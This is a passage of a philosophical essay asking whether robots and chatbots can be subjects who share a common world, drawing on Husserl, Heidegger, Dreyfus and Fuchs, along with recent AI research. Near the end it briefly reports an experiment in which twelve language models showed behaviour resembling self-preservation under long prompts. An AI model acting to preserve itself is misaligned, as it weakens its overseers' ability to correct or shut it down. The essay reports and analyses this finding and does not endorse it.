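With a humanoid robot, pairing can at least begin. Ferro (2022), in *Meeting the Gaze of the Robot*, reviews studies in which robots look people in the eye. In one, by Schellen and colleagues, participants who had been deceptive tended to be more honest after the child-like robot iCub made eye contact with them. In another, Kelley and colleagues found that a robot's gaze did not engage the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in eye contact between people. Neemeh cites work by Abubshait and Wiese in which people automatically followed a robot's gaze however human it looked, but kept following it only if they took the robot to have a mind. These results suggest that people respond to a robot's eyes partly as they would to human eyes. They are weaker evidence that anyone experienced the robot as a subject, since people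 can also follow a pointing arrow or behave better in front of a camera.

Ferro argues that people do feel empathy for such a robot, but a different kind, because they see its eyes as part of a machine-body. A man with two prosthetic eyes, by contrast, still looks at us as a human being. Husserl can accommodate some of this, since he allows the two members of a pair to overlap only partially. Someone might see the robot as looking at her but, because of its metal hands, not see it as able to feel a pinch.

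Ferro's argument has a weak point, however. She says that empathy requires both a likeness and an awareness that the other's experience differs from one's own. In her view, the robot meets the second condition because we know that it is neither human nor alive. But knowing that something isn't alive isn't the same as being aware of its experience, since we also know this about the wax figure once we realize it is wax.

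Neemeh reports that Husserl thought people could perceive only organic bodies as minded, and suggests that the research on robots counts against him. Dorion Cairns, who translated the *Cartesian Meditations* into English, went much further in his revision of the Fifth Meditation. According to Embree's *Aufbau to Animism* (2006), Cairns held that we automatically transfer the sense of being both physical and psychic to everything in the objective world, and distinguish animate from inanimate things only at a higher, cultural level. If Cairns is right, a robot doesn't have to be especially like us to appear minded at first, and we need to explain instead why we stop seeing most things as minded.

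Pairing in the original sense cannot begin with a chatbot that communicates only in writing, because it has no body that resembles the user's and so no place from which it could view the room. Yet the user may find its messages patient or irritable, and each new message may fit the last. Husserl thought that we recognise such "higher" mental life by its style, from our familiarity with our own, but that we must first understand the other's body as perceiving and moving. With a chatbot, the user may recognise the style without having such a body to understand first.

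Letters and phone calls don't clearly show that the lower level is unnecessary. Someone who reads a letter still takes the writer to be a person with a body, who sat somewhere to write it and whom she might meet. Husserl says that cultural objects such as books refer us back to subjects, usually other subjects. A user who experiences a chatbot as someone may be relying on her experience of letters from people. If so, she is assuming an embodied person who isn't there, rather than encountering a disembodied one. A spoken conversation would be a harder case for Husserl if one's own voice can be the basis of pairing, as he once suggested.

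### If the behaviour never became discordant

The wax lady's stillness reveals that she is not a person. Husserl writes that another's body proves itself to be a lived body "solely" in its harmonious behaviour. If the household robot looked human and never behaved discordantly, even over many years, it seems that nothing could cancel our experience of it as another subject.

The machine's owner might open a panel in its back and find motors. It may still behave as before, but she has seen something new about its body, and Husserl allows what we perceive to annul a transfer of meaning. Whether motors should annul it depends on what meaning was transferred. The English translation uses "animate organism", which sounds biological, but the German word is *Leib*, or lived body, and motors are not obviously inconsistent with that. They would be if, as Neemeh reports, Husserl thought that only an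 organic body could appear as a lived body.

She might also learn that a man in another town controls the robot. She would then stop experiencing the robot as a subject, but she would still think that someone had been talking to her. Or she might read a full account of how its software selects its movements and conclude that nobody is there. That judgement may not change what she perceives. The visitor to the waxworks can come to see only wax because the figure does nothing to make it seem like a lady again. But the robot will keep looking up when its owner comes in, so she may go on seeing it as pleased to see her even though she believes that it isn't.

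Husserl says that whatever I harmoniously confirm as someone else is, for me, an existing other. He also says that this confirmation is never beyond all doubt, because it depends on how experience continues. But the owner takes the robot to have experience of its own. If it has none, she is wrong, even if nothing ever corrects her. Husserl's account can therefore explain how a machine might appear as a subject, perhaps permanently, but it does not show that the machine is one.

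### Whether the robot could take part in a common world

The robot would have to go through the same steps itself to help constitute a common world in Husserl's sense. Engineers can reproduce some of the structure of these steps. A robot can match an observed person's posture to positions of its own joints and calculate what its camera would show from where she is standing, so it can work out that a coat hides the keys from her. But on Husserl's account, the meaning that perceivers transfer to another body comes from their continuing experience of their own body. If the robot has no such experience, it has no such meaning to transfer, although its calculation may be correct.

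The robot could still help people find out about the world. If it reports that the keys are on the table, its owner has one more reason to think so, just as a thermometer gives her a reason to think the room is cold. When a second person is at the table, by contrast, the table is an object for both of them, and each can take the other to be seeing it. Husserl builds communication on this, through what he calls social acts, in which one subject addresses another as "you". If the owner experiences the robot as a subject but it has no experience, any community between them exists only from her side.

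Husserl writes that he can only find other subjects and "cannot create others". He means that a person cannot create them by imagining herself or the world otherwise, which is not an objection to building them. An engineer who built a robot would still have to find out whether it was a subject, just as parents do not decide by thinking that their child has a mind.

If the robot were a subject, it would already share one world with us. Husserl argues that there can be only one objective nature and one community of subjects, including any animals there may be in distant star systems with which we have no contact. The robot would still have to learn the customs of the household, like Husserl's traveller among strangers.

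### Animals and children as variations

Husserl treats animals, as well as humans, as subjects. In *Cartesian Meditations*, he describes animals as abnormal "variants" of one's own humanness, where "abnormal" means departing from a standard. Each person first takes herself as the standard for other people, and human beings are the standard for animals. Husserl also applies the term "abnormal" to blind and deaf people, whose world differs from other people's in some layers but not all.

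Neemeh shows how this works in Husserl's other writings. A person sees the cat itself as a sensing body, and understands what it does in terms of what it wants. This is easy with cats and dogs, whose organs and movements resemble ours, but it is hard with snails and tapeworms and fails with plants. A Venus flytrap has something like a mouth, but it hardly moves, so we do not perceive it as having a mind. Neemeh adds that, for Husserl, shared instincts and drives help us understand other species without reflection.

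Children also depart from the standard, but they grow into it. Husserl says every child has to build up an "idea of the world" as it develops. In the *Crisis*, he observes that children get to know the world in its full sense through the mature people who raise them. He treats children and animals there as analogues of ourselves, who have experience but do not yet, or do not at all, contribute to the world as reason establishes it. So a being can be a subject without being a full partner in constituting the common world.

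This seems to leave room for machines, since Husserl doesn't give a closed list of variations. A robot that perceived by laser ranging and had no sense of smell would differ from us in some layers, as many animals do. But a cat has the lower layers of human life, such as hunger and a body that it moves and feels, without much of the culture built on them, whereas a chatbot produces much that belongs to culture and shows no sign of the lower layers. Husserl thought that the higher layers rest on the lower, so he could not simply place the chatbot further along the line from people to cats and snails. The scheme also applies only to variants of a subject, so we could use it to describe what sort of subject a machine was only if we had some other reason to think it was one.

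### A lived centre without biology

Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, argues that the lived centre from which a world becomes meaningful need not be biological. The argument depends on the premise that a body's sense of its own state is an informational relation. If that is true, an artificial system with the right structure could in principle be a subject. Pae builds a simple model of part of that structure.

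The agent moves about a simulated grid of 15 by 15 cells. Its body consists of a single number, *u*, which Pae calls viability. At each step,

next *u* = 0.995*u* − 0.002 − 0.001*m* + 0.05*A*,

where *m* is 1 if the agent has just moved and 0 otherwise, and *A* measures how favourable its cell is, from about 0.5 in the top row to −0.5 in the bottom row. Leaving aside the slight decay in the first term, an agent that stays put gains 0.023 per step at the top and loses 0.027 at the bottom. It does not receive *u* itself. It receives a value between 0 and 1 that rises with *u*, together with noisy hints about how favourable the neighbouring cells are. Its observations of its surroundings also become more reliable towards the right of the grid.

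Pae gives the agent a slowly changing internal state, the "perspective", which influences how it processes its observations. Training also includes "conation", which makes the agent favour actions that it predicts will be good for its body. Late in training, agents with both features spent a median of 69.0% of their time in the top-right ninth of the grid. Agents without conation spent a median of 38.4% there, although they had also learned to predict how their actions would affect *u*. Pae then lowered *u* for twenty steps and compared the perspective afterwards with that of an undisturbed run. The median difference was 0.25 in the complete agents, but only 0.04 in agents whose perspective received no information about errors in predicting the body.

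Those last agents still spent 70.1% of their time in the top-right ninth. So the bodily history in the perspective made almost no difference to where the agents went, and someone watching them move probably couldn't have told which agents had it. This fits Husserl's problem with harmonious behaviour, because two systems can act alike while their bodies play different roles in how they process the world.

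The model does not establish the condition in Pae's argument that a sense of one's own body is just an informational relation. Husserl's critics and defenders could accept all the numerical results and still disagree about that. The agent also depends on its designer for much of its bodily life. Pae chose the rule by which it prefers greater viability, and it learned from the true changes in *u*, which the simulation supplied, though it never had access to *u* itself. Pae does not claim that the agent is conscious, and describes the work as a test of minimal structural roles.

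The agent is also alone in the grid. It has a body of a sort and a position from which it observes, but it never meets a second body that it could treat as having its own position and viability. Testing even the outward structure of pairing would require at least two agents. One would have to use what it had learned about its own body to anticipate how the grid affects the other, without the designer having told it that the two were alike.

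## Does understanding others require a world one cares about, as Heidegger held?

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that people live from the outset among useful things and other people, and that they can do so because their own lives matter to them. He denied that anyone is ever in the position Husserl started from, in which a person experiences her own body and must still come to experience anyone else. If Heidegger is right, a machine to which nothing matters could not understand people as they understand one another, however accurately it modelled them.

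### Keys, locks and doors

Heidegger uses *Dasein*, an ordinary German word for existence, to name the kind of being that each of us has. Dasein's basic condition is being-in-the-world. The "in" means involvement, as when someone is in business or in love, and has little to do with how a coin is in a pocket.

We mostly meet things as equipment. A woman leaving her house locks the door with her key while thinking about her bus, without first perceiving a notched piece of brass and then assigning it a use. Heidegger calls things ready-to-hand when we meet them in use like this, and present-at-hand when we merely look at them and describe their properties.

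For Heidegger, no piece of equipment makes sense by itself. In his example, a hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening things, and fastening them protects against bad weather. That protection is for the sake of someone's having shelter. The series stops there because having shelter is a way for someone to live, and Heidegger calls such an end a "for-the-sake-of-which".

This web of purposes is easiest to notice when something is missing. When the woman pats her pockets and finds no keys, the lock, the bus and the people waiting for her at work all become pressing. The onlooker sees what she is doing because he is familiar with the same web of purposes.

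Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who did most to bring Heidegger into debates about AI, thinks that the most basic experience of equipment involves no objects. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he quotes a 1925 lecture course in which Heidegger says that the "for writing" or the "for going in and out" is given first, rather than the desk or the door. On this reading, someone absorbed in leaving a room just goes out, without experiencing the door as a door.

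### Being-with comes before empathy

Equipment also involves other people. The coat next to the woman's belongs to her partner, a locksmith fitted the lock, and someone drives the bus. Heidegger describes others as those "from whom one mostly does not distinguish oneself", meaning the people she lives among, who do the kinds of things she does. He calls living among others in this way being-with and regards it as part of being-in-the-world. It is true of her even when nobody else is there, which is why she can be lonely in an empty house.

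In section 26 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger therefore denies that empathy is "a primordial existential phenomenon". He argues that people live with others before they wonder what someone is thinking, just as they use things before they study them. In lectures soon afterwards, he objected that the word "empathy" suggests an "I" that begins inside its own sphere and must find a way into someone else's, whereas Dasein is already outside.

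Heidegger did not think that understanding others is always easy. In the same passage, he warns that people can mislead themselves about one another and settle for substitutes for real understanding, and he leaves explaining how this happens to a further inquiry. The onlooker also can't tell from being-with alone that the woman will search her coat before the kitchen. He may well have to simulate her to work that out, and Heidegger's argument doesn't show otherwise.

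The argument is about what simulating another mind presupposes. In Gordon's account, a person who simulates others assumes by default that they face the same facts as he does, and an engineer could give a robot that default. Heidegger would say that the robot still lacked being-with, because being-with is part of an existence like ours and not an assumption about other people. He explains that existence in terms of care.

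### Care

Heidegger uses "care" as a technical term for the structure of an existence whose own being matters to it, not for worry or affection. He describes several sides of it. The woman at the door is already in a situation, with a job, a household and a flustered mood that she did not choose. She is also ahead of herself, because she is trying to get to work and perhaps to be someone her colleagues can rely on. Meanwhile, she is busy with her pockets. The keys matter to her now, and the umbrella stand doesn't, because of where she is trying to get and the kind of life she is trying to lead.

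A robot can have a goal and choose actions to reach it. But if the goal is only a condition that its designers want it to bring about, the robot has nothing at stake in reaching it. This is what Heidegger's followers mean when they say that a machine has no world.

### Dreyfus and the frame problem

In 1963, Dreyfus evaluated the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were programming computers to solve problems by manipulating symbols. He came to think that AI researchers had unknowingly turned an old philosophical picture of the mind into a research programme. In that picture, the world consists of meaningless facts, and the mind adds values or functions to them. Heidegger had already objected that a value is just one more fact. For example, "Keys have the function of opening locks" leaves out the burglars that locks guard against and the skill of turning a stiff key in the dark.

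Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real difficulty was determining which facts were relevant in a given situation, not storing them.

One form of this difficulty is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. Suppose the household robot stores a list of facts: the keys are on the table, the kettle is on and the cat is asleep. When the woman picks up the keys, the robot has to update their location and keep the entries for the kettle and the cat the same. A programmer could write down, for each action, every fact it leaves unchanged, but with 200 actions and 5,000 facts, that could require up to a million statements.

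Logicians have found shorter ways to do this. Roughly, the program assumes that every fact stays the same unless a rule says otherwise. The rules still have to cover the exceptions, which depend on the situation. Taking the keys doesn't affect dinner unless the neighbour was going to use them to let himself in and turn on the oven.

Minsky suggested giving the computer "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts normally relevant to them. A frame for leaving the house might list keys, coat, phone and weather. But before the robot can use this frame, it has to recognise that the woman is leaving the house, rather than coming home or looking for her cigarettes. If it needs a second frame to identify the features relevant to recognising this, it will need a third to choose the second. Dreyfus concluded that any program based on frames would face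 an endless regress.

He also argued that no list of relevant facts could be complete. People betting on a horse usually consider its age, its past races, its jockey and its competitors. Yet a bettor who learns that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just fought with the owner, can see that this might decide the race. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who believed that the mind is a kind of computer, admitted that no one had any idea how to program this ability to draw on everything one believes to answer a single question.

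The regress argument is a strong objection to programs that select a description by consulting another description. It does not rule out that a computer could pick out what is relevant in some other way. Dreyfus himself had to accept that there is another way, since people pick out what is relevant and their brains are physical systems.

Dreyfus's explanation is that experience changes how situations look to us. A teacher learns to ignore the chalk dust in the corners and attend to the marks on the board. When the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She never has to work out that writing on the board doesn't affect the windows, because nothing in her experience has made her treat the two as connected. He adds that situations at the edge of her attention can draw her away from what she is doing if they have mattered before.

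He finds a possible mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how rabbits smell. When a hungry rabbit sniffs something and finds food, the connections in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells, change according to how well the food satisfied it. When the rabbit later smells something similar, activity across the whole bulb settles into a pattern, somewhat like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. According to Freeman, the pattern reflects what the smell means for the rabbit, and each new smell it learns slightly changes all the other patterns. So the rabbit does not have to search through stored facts about carrots to find the relevant ones.

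### Computers that do not give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland made a related charge about language. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises it with his phrase that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland thought that we can understand some things people say only if we have a sense of ourselves that events can enlarge or diminish, as they do when we feel guilt, shame or embarrassment. In one of his examples, someone can't properly translate a story into German without understanding why what happened was embarrassing.

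This could mean that the translator must know what embarrasses people, or that she must be able to feel embarrassed. If a program consistently found German words that preserved the embarrassment, that would show that translating the story does not require the feeling. Haugeland could reply that the program still did not understand the story, but then we could no longer test understanding by the quality of the translation.

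Dreyfus's critique has the same ambiguity. He claims that machines without a background like ours can't pick out what is relevant in open situations, which is a claim about performance. He also claims that nothing matters to such machines, which is a claim about care. He connects the two by arguing that people find their way around because things matter to them. If that connection fails, the evidence could refute the first claim without affecting the second.

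### A kitchen that makes decisions easy

Some engineers accepted much of the criticism and tried to build on it. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of storing and updating a description of the world. Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but he pointed out that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, so they never had to deal with changes in what was relevant.

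Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) gave another reply. It defines a lifeworld as an environment described in terms of the customary ways of doing things in it. People and cats can share a kitchen but inhabit different lifeworlds, because they use its cupboards and window sills differently. Agre and Horswill emphasise how much thinking a lifeworld can save. Nobody has to remember where a particular shop keeps its butter, since shops keep it in a dairy section that customers can see from a distance. Hospital staff can't see germs, but they wash their hands and wrap clean instruments in paper whether or not anyone is infected, so they don't have to work out which objects are dangerous.

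Their formal model begins with an environment *E* = (*S*, *A*), where *S* is the set of states the environment can be in and *A* is the set of available actions. Each action takes the environment from one state to another. A policy *p*: *S* → *A* assigns an action to every state, and it solves a problem if following it eventually leads to a goal state. A policy describes what an agent does, but not how its program works.

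Agre and Horswill use this model to explain why Toast, their simulated breakfast cook, succeeds. An egg in the simulated kitchen goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and then to burnt if the cook leaves it too long. At each stage only one action moves it forward, so the cook can look up what to do. Ten eggs have 5¹⁰ possible combinations of states, nearly ten million, but the cook does not need a rule for each combination. It can use the same short table for every egg, because breaking one egg does nothing to the others.

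The cook also needs clean tools. A whisk is either clean or dirty, and washing it affects nothing else. The cook can therefore treat a problem with dirty tools as the simpler problem with clean ones, plus some washing. It can make toast while an egg is cooking by switching between the two tasks. Agre and Horswill prove that this works if the tasks involve separate objects and the cook keeps returning to both.

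Toast stores no plan and no model of the kitchen. It can see from a beaten egg what to do next, and it can choose which egg to work on by always taking the leftmost unfinished one. Without an order like this, it might keep starting new eggs and never finish any. Similarly, if everyone in a house hangs their keys on a hook by the front door, a household robot can find them without keeping track of who had them last.

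This answers part of the frame problem. People often don't have to work out what an action will leave unchanged, because they have arranged their surroundings to keep things separate. Agre and Horswill say that people still do their more difficult thinking, but against a background of familiar and fairly reliable arrangements.

But the designers decided in advance which features of the kitchen Toast would respond to. If smoke came from the dining room, or a customer said she was allergic to eggs, Toast would keep cooking unless someone had included smoke or allergies in the simulation. Dreyfus made this objection to an earlier program by Agre and David Chapman, Pengi, which played a video game in which the player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi treated a block as something to kick, not as an object with a list of properties. Dreyfus admitted that, in this respect, Agre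 had understood readiness-to-hand better than he had. But a rule still determined when Pengi kicked, and Pengi learned nothing from the result.

Toast shares the human lifeworld only in a limited sense. It relies on the structure that people give to a kitchen, but the cook makes breakfast for the customers, and nothing in the model is for the cook's own sake.

### Wheeler's Heideggerian cognitive science

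Michael Wheeler, in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), argued that a Heideggerian science of the mind was already emerging from research on how bodies and surroundings contribute to thinking. He thought the success of this science, more than the failure of the older approach, would vindicate Heidegger. He kept a role for mental representations, but only "action-oriented" ones. A robot with such a representation would represent a key as something to grasp, within reach on its left, for as long as it needed to, rather than store the key's position on a map of the house.

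Dreyfus replied that if the robot has many such representations, something has to determine which are relevant now, so the frame problem returns. Wheeler also believed that direct causal interaction with the surroundings, without representations, would help solve the problem. Dreyfus agreed but complained that Wheeler, instead of explaining how, asked readers to trust his informed intuitions.

Dreyfus's reply is convincing if the robot has to search through its representations, but less so if learning has shaped the robot so that a situation triggers the right one directly. Dreyfus accepts that something similar happens in rabbits, although he denies that the patterns in their brains are representations. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a representation.

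Dreyfus thought the remaining obstacle was the body. Freeman had programmed a model of his account of the brain, and Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle model the changes from one pattern to the next. But a smell means something to a rabbit because the rabbit gets hungry. Dreyfus argued that for things to be significant to a machine as they are to us, the program would need a model of a body "very much like ours", with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building one.

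Heidegger might not have recognised all of this as his own view. Dreyfus says in a note that he is discussing the kind of significance people share with animals, and setting aside the kind that depends on taking a stand on one's own life. Masís, in *The Primacy of Phenomenology Over Cognitivism*, complains that Dreyfus drew on phenomenology selectively, and that cognitive scientists have turned Dasein into "human agency". So a machine might lack at least two things: needs, such as hunger, and a life that it has to make something of.

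### Can machines now pick out what is relevant?

In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus observed that computers were good at logic but bad at recognising patterns and using language. He thought the logical abilities might depend on the other two, which would explain why progress had been so slow. Machines have since become fluent in language without a human body or human needs.

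Completing long tasks is better evidence than fluency alone that a machine can pick out what is relevant. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the figure was about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond that.

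Most of METR's tasks involve software. A programmer who spends two days fixing a fault in a large program has to find the few lines that matter among many thousands and notice when a change in one place will cause trouble elsewhere. This closely resembles the frame problem, and nobody tells the model which lines matter. If Dreyfus meant that no machine without human needs could do this, he was wrong.

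But METR has to decide beforehand what counts as completing a task, and a model with a given horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. The results are also weak evidence about homes, where Dreyfus expected the body to matter most. For *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model on recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In tests, robots running the model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The model first predicts in words what to do next, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements. Since no one had described the test homes to it, it had to identify the plates and the sink itself.

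It also made mistakes, including one that Dreyfus would have expected. While putting things away, a robot sometimes opened and closed the same drawer many times. Someone tidying a bedroom normally doesn't do this, because she can tell when she has finished with the drawer. But the company reported that this failure was occasional, and the robots did much that Dreyfus thought required a body and needs like ours.

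The tests also did not require the robots to choose what to do. People told them what to clean, so they did not have to notice that someone at the front door had lost her keys, or decide whether finding them was more urgent than the dishes. The results therefore weaken the performance claim considerably for activities that someone has already chosen, but are much weaker evidence about choosing between activities as the situation changes.

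They also suggest that Dreyfus was half right about the frame problem. The systems that made progress learned from many examples instead of looking up the relevant facts in a list that someone wrote. Each round of training adjusts connections that they use for many different purposes, which is a little like what Freeman found in rabbits. But hunger did not guide that learning. Dreyfus might answer that human needs guided it indirectly, because people produced the text and chose the tasks. That would explain how a machine can do without needs of its own, but he would then have to give up his demand that it have a body like ours.

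### Computing relevance without caring

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) accepts that Dreyfus was partly wrong about engineering and defends the claim about care separately. Shakeri agrees that the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can find what is relevant in a text without a regress of rules, but argues that it only calculates relevance and does not care about anything.

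The calculation is called attention. As a transformer processes a word, it gives each word that it can draw on a score, which it gets by multiplying together, entry by entry, two lists of numbers that it has computed for the pair and adding up the results. After scaling the scores, it turns them into weights:

weight of word *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*sₙ*)).

Suppose that at "patted" in the sentence "Her keys had gone, so she patted her pockets", the scaled scores are 2 for "keys", 1 for "gone" and 0 for "so", ignoring the other words. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The transformer combines information from the three words in those proportions and repeats the process many times with different scores.

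Shakeri notes that the weights always add up to 1, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it. Everything has to be comparable on a single scale. A person may find that some things, such as a promise to a friend and a sum of money, cannot be compared in this way. Shakeri also distinguishes uncertainty, which a model can express as a probability such as 60%, from situations that call for commitment.

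However, we can't conclude from the mathematics that nothing matters to the system. Freeman describes the rabbit's brain activity as settling like a ball in a bowl, also without referring to care. We could describe a person's brain activity in similar terms while she kept her promise. If we look for care among the parts of a mechanism, we probably won't find it in anyone.

Shakeri answers this kind of objection by saying that an animal's brain calculates within a life that can end. A zebra running from a lion has something at stake, while a language model that gives a bad answer goes on to the next one. Shakeri's claim about care depends on a separate question, which is whether only living things can have anything at stake.

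Shakeri finds the same lack of stakes in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program usually multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Shakeri says engineers do this to keep the total reward finite, not to represent death. But with γ = 0.99, the program should make the same choices as if it counted rewards in full and had a 1% chance of being shut down for good after each step. So we can't tell from its choices whether it is treating its future as limited.

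### What difference would care make?

One observable difference, Shakeri suggests, is that people can ask whether they should be pursuing a goal at all, whereas a machine without care has nothing that would lead it to ask. For example, an algorithm that allocates medical treatment may cut costs by denying it to expensive patients, and one that recommends posts may promote outrage because people click on it. A manager who makes her staff work to an algorithm's schedule may still feel that something is wrong.

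The comparison isn't fair, because the manager can speak and the algorithms can't. An algorithm that only ranks posts has no way to object to ranking them, and neither would a person who could communicate only by ranking posts. A chatbot is a better comparison, and chatbots do sometimes refuse a task or question its purpose. Shakeri could say that they learned this from human writing, or that their training rewarded it. But then questioning a goal doesn't show whether a system cares, and we need some other sign.

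Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that language models state falsehoods fluently because they lack care, mood and a lived sense of time. In one of their examples, a user asks how Aristotle's philosophy benefited from what he learned from Galileo, who lived some 1,900 years after him. A model may explain this at length, even if it gives the right dates for both men when asked. In another example, the user says that a candle melted a plastic cup "because it was too close" and asks which was too close.

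These examples are useful because anyone can try them. But Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that the best models are now less likely to fall for the Galileo question. They attribute this to additional training and checks, which they say can hide the problem but never solve it. If errors confirm their view and correct answers only show that the problem is hidden, no answer can count against that view. They also claim that a model can't hold back because it must always produce another word, but it can produce the words "I don't know". A better test would compare questions that are supposed to require care with equally difficult ones that are not, to see whether models do worse on the first kind even as they improve overall.

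They also ran an experiment with twelve language models, in which long prompts led to behaviour that resembled self-preservation. They call this behaviour simulated, which may be right, but the case shows how hard it is to find a behavioural sign of care. They attribute the models' errors to a lack of care, but don't take apparent concern for survival as evidence of care.

Heidegger's account suggests looking at how an agent's activities are connected. If the woman at the door learns that she has lost her job, the bus, the alarm clock and the morning rush all lose their urgency without her having to reconsider each one, because they were for the sake of the same life. A robot that cared might similarly change many of its activities, without instructions, when its own prospects changed. This would be better evidence of caring than a single complaint about a task, and harder to produce by training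 the robot on one situation at a time.

It would still not be proof, because an engineer could connect all the robot's activities to its battery level, so that they changed together whenever the battery ran low. Pae's simulated agent already has a simple version of this, and anyone who denies that it really cares will point out that Pae decided viability should count. That objection is about where the agent's concern came from, so watching the agent for longer can't settle it.

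## Must a participant in the lifeworld be alive?

People often deny that anything matters to a robot because it isn't alive. The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs (2022) develops this reason into a full argument in *Understanding Sophia?*, which is named after a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Sophia makes eye contact, displays about 60 emotional signals and has joked about the English weather on a talk show.

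Fuchs grants that people can understand how Sophia works, and that they can take information from its sentences as they would from an instruction manual. He asks whether they can understand it as someone, by taking what it says as an expression of its intentions, beliefs and feelings. His argument that they can't runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand someone, we have to presuppose that she shares our form of life, which he calls conviviality.
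2. Only a being that feels can share our form of life.
3. Only a living organism feels, because feeling arises as the organism regulates its own precarious state.
4. People assemble robots from parts, and robots do not maintain themselves by metabolism.
5. So robots cannot share our form of life, and anyone who thinks she understands one as someone is under an illusion.

The argument depends on the premise that feeling can arise only from self-regulation in organisms. If feeling could arise in some other way elsewhere, nothing would follow about robots.

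### What people presuppose about one another

The shared form of life is largely biological. People are born and grow, need air, food and warmth, sleep and wake, and will die. They interpret what others say against this background. When the woman at the front door says she is freezing, the onlooker, according to Fuchs, perceives her from the start as a living being like himself, rather than working out from her behavior that she can feel cold.

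In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that we could say a machine thinks if people exchanging written messages with it couldn't tell it from a human being. Some objected that such a machine might have no consciousness. Turing answered that nobody can check this in other people either, so the objection leads to solipsism. Fuchs responds that we never based our belief that other people are conscious on how well they perform, so we don't have to attribute consciousness to a machine that performs equally well.

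That is a good answer to Turing, since it explains how someone can doubt the machine without doubting her neighbours. But it concerns what people take for granted, which can be wrong. The visitor to Husserl's waxworks took a wax figure for a living lady. People could also make the opposite mistake. Fuchs says that we can empathise only with members of our own species, or of other species whose expressions are similar enough to ours. If life arose separately on another planet and the animals there expressed pain by changing their smell, we might therefore fail to empathise with them even though they were in pain.

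Fuchs allows that people might come to regard machines as sentient systems of a different kind, and he asks whether they could be right. He bases his answer on biology rather than on what people presuppose.

### Does understanding require a feeling?

In Fuchs's example, a friend asks him for a hammer. To understand her, he has to connect the word with what he already knows about hammers, grasp what she wants, and know with his body how to pick one up and hand it over. He experiences this understanding as a feeling of familiarity, an implicit "I understood". He regards handing over the hammer as merely a consequence of understanding.

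The feeling is an unreliable sign of understanding, however. Most people have listened to an explanation that seemed clear and found an hour later that they couldn't repeat it. A carpenter who has passed hammers to the same colleague for twenty years may feel nothing when he does it again, but it would be strange to say that he has stopped understanding the request. Perhaps the familiarity is so constant that he doesn't notice it. But then we need other evidence that it is there, and the obvious evidence is that he hands over the hammer.

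Fuchs is more convincing about what it is to be addressed. When someone speaks to us, we understand that she means us to understand her, and she takes us to be capable of it. This gives us what philosophers call "we-intentionality", a sense of doing something together. If only one of the two is a subject, there is no "we", however good the sentences are. So shared understanding requires two subjects, but whether both must have a metabolism is a separate question.

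### How staying alive could give things meaning

The link between life and feeling depends on autopoiesis. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term for the organisation of a system that continually produces its own parts and boundary. A candle flame sustains itself for a while but isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't make its own wick. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains autopoiesis with a single free-living cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, nucleic acids and fats. These molecules fold and assemble properly only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by controlling what passes through its membrane. This control requires the membrane and special transport proteins, which the cell makes from the molecules its metabolism supplies. Each of these processes depends on another and makes another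 possible.

In 1966, the philosopher Hans Jonas described life as a predicament, because an organism has to keep exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings or it dies. A stone doesn't have to do anything to remain a stone. Jonas also saw a kind of freedom in this need, because the organism's own activity partly determines what it does next.

An organism's needs give things value for it, without anyone having to assign that value. Sugar is just a molecule, but it is good for a bacterium that needs it to survive, and a toxin is bad for that bacterium. Ezequiel Di Paolo, on whom Fuchs also draws, emphasises that an organism has to register when it is drifting out of balance and respond before it dies. This ability makes some situations better or worse for the organism while it lives; without it, the only difference would be between being alive and being dead.

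Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned these ideas into principles for designing artificial agents. They argue that a robot needs more than a body and sensors. Its designers should create conditions in which it generates and sustains an identity that it could lose, and adapts its behaviour to that risk. Its goals would then come from what it needed to continue existing, so the designers would not have to specify them.

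Fuchs says that higher animals feel the state of their body's balance as hunger, thirst, discomfort or satisfaction. He holds that this basic experience comes from regulating the whole body, which the brainstem already integrates, and that all thinking builds on this experience.

The argument is weakest where it links self-production to feeling. A person under a general anaesthetic continues to metabolise and make new cells, yet she feels nothing. Jaeger says that a single cell has no mental representations, though he counts it as an agent. So producing oneself isn't enough for feeling. Fuchs needs only the claim that it is necessary, but something else must still turn regulation into feeling. This is presumably something about how brains work, and researchers who identify it may find that it doesn't depend on metabolism.

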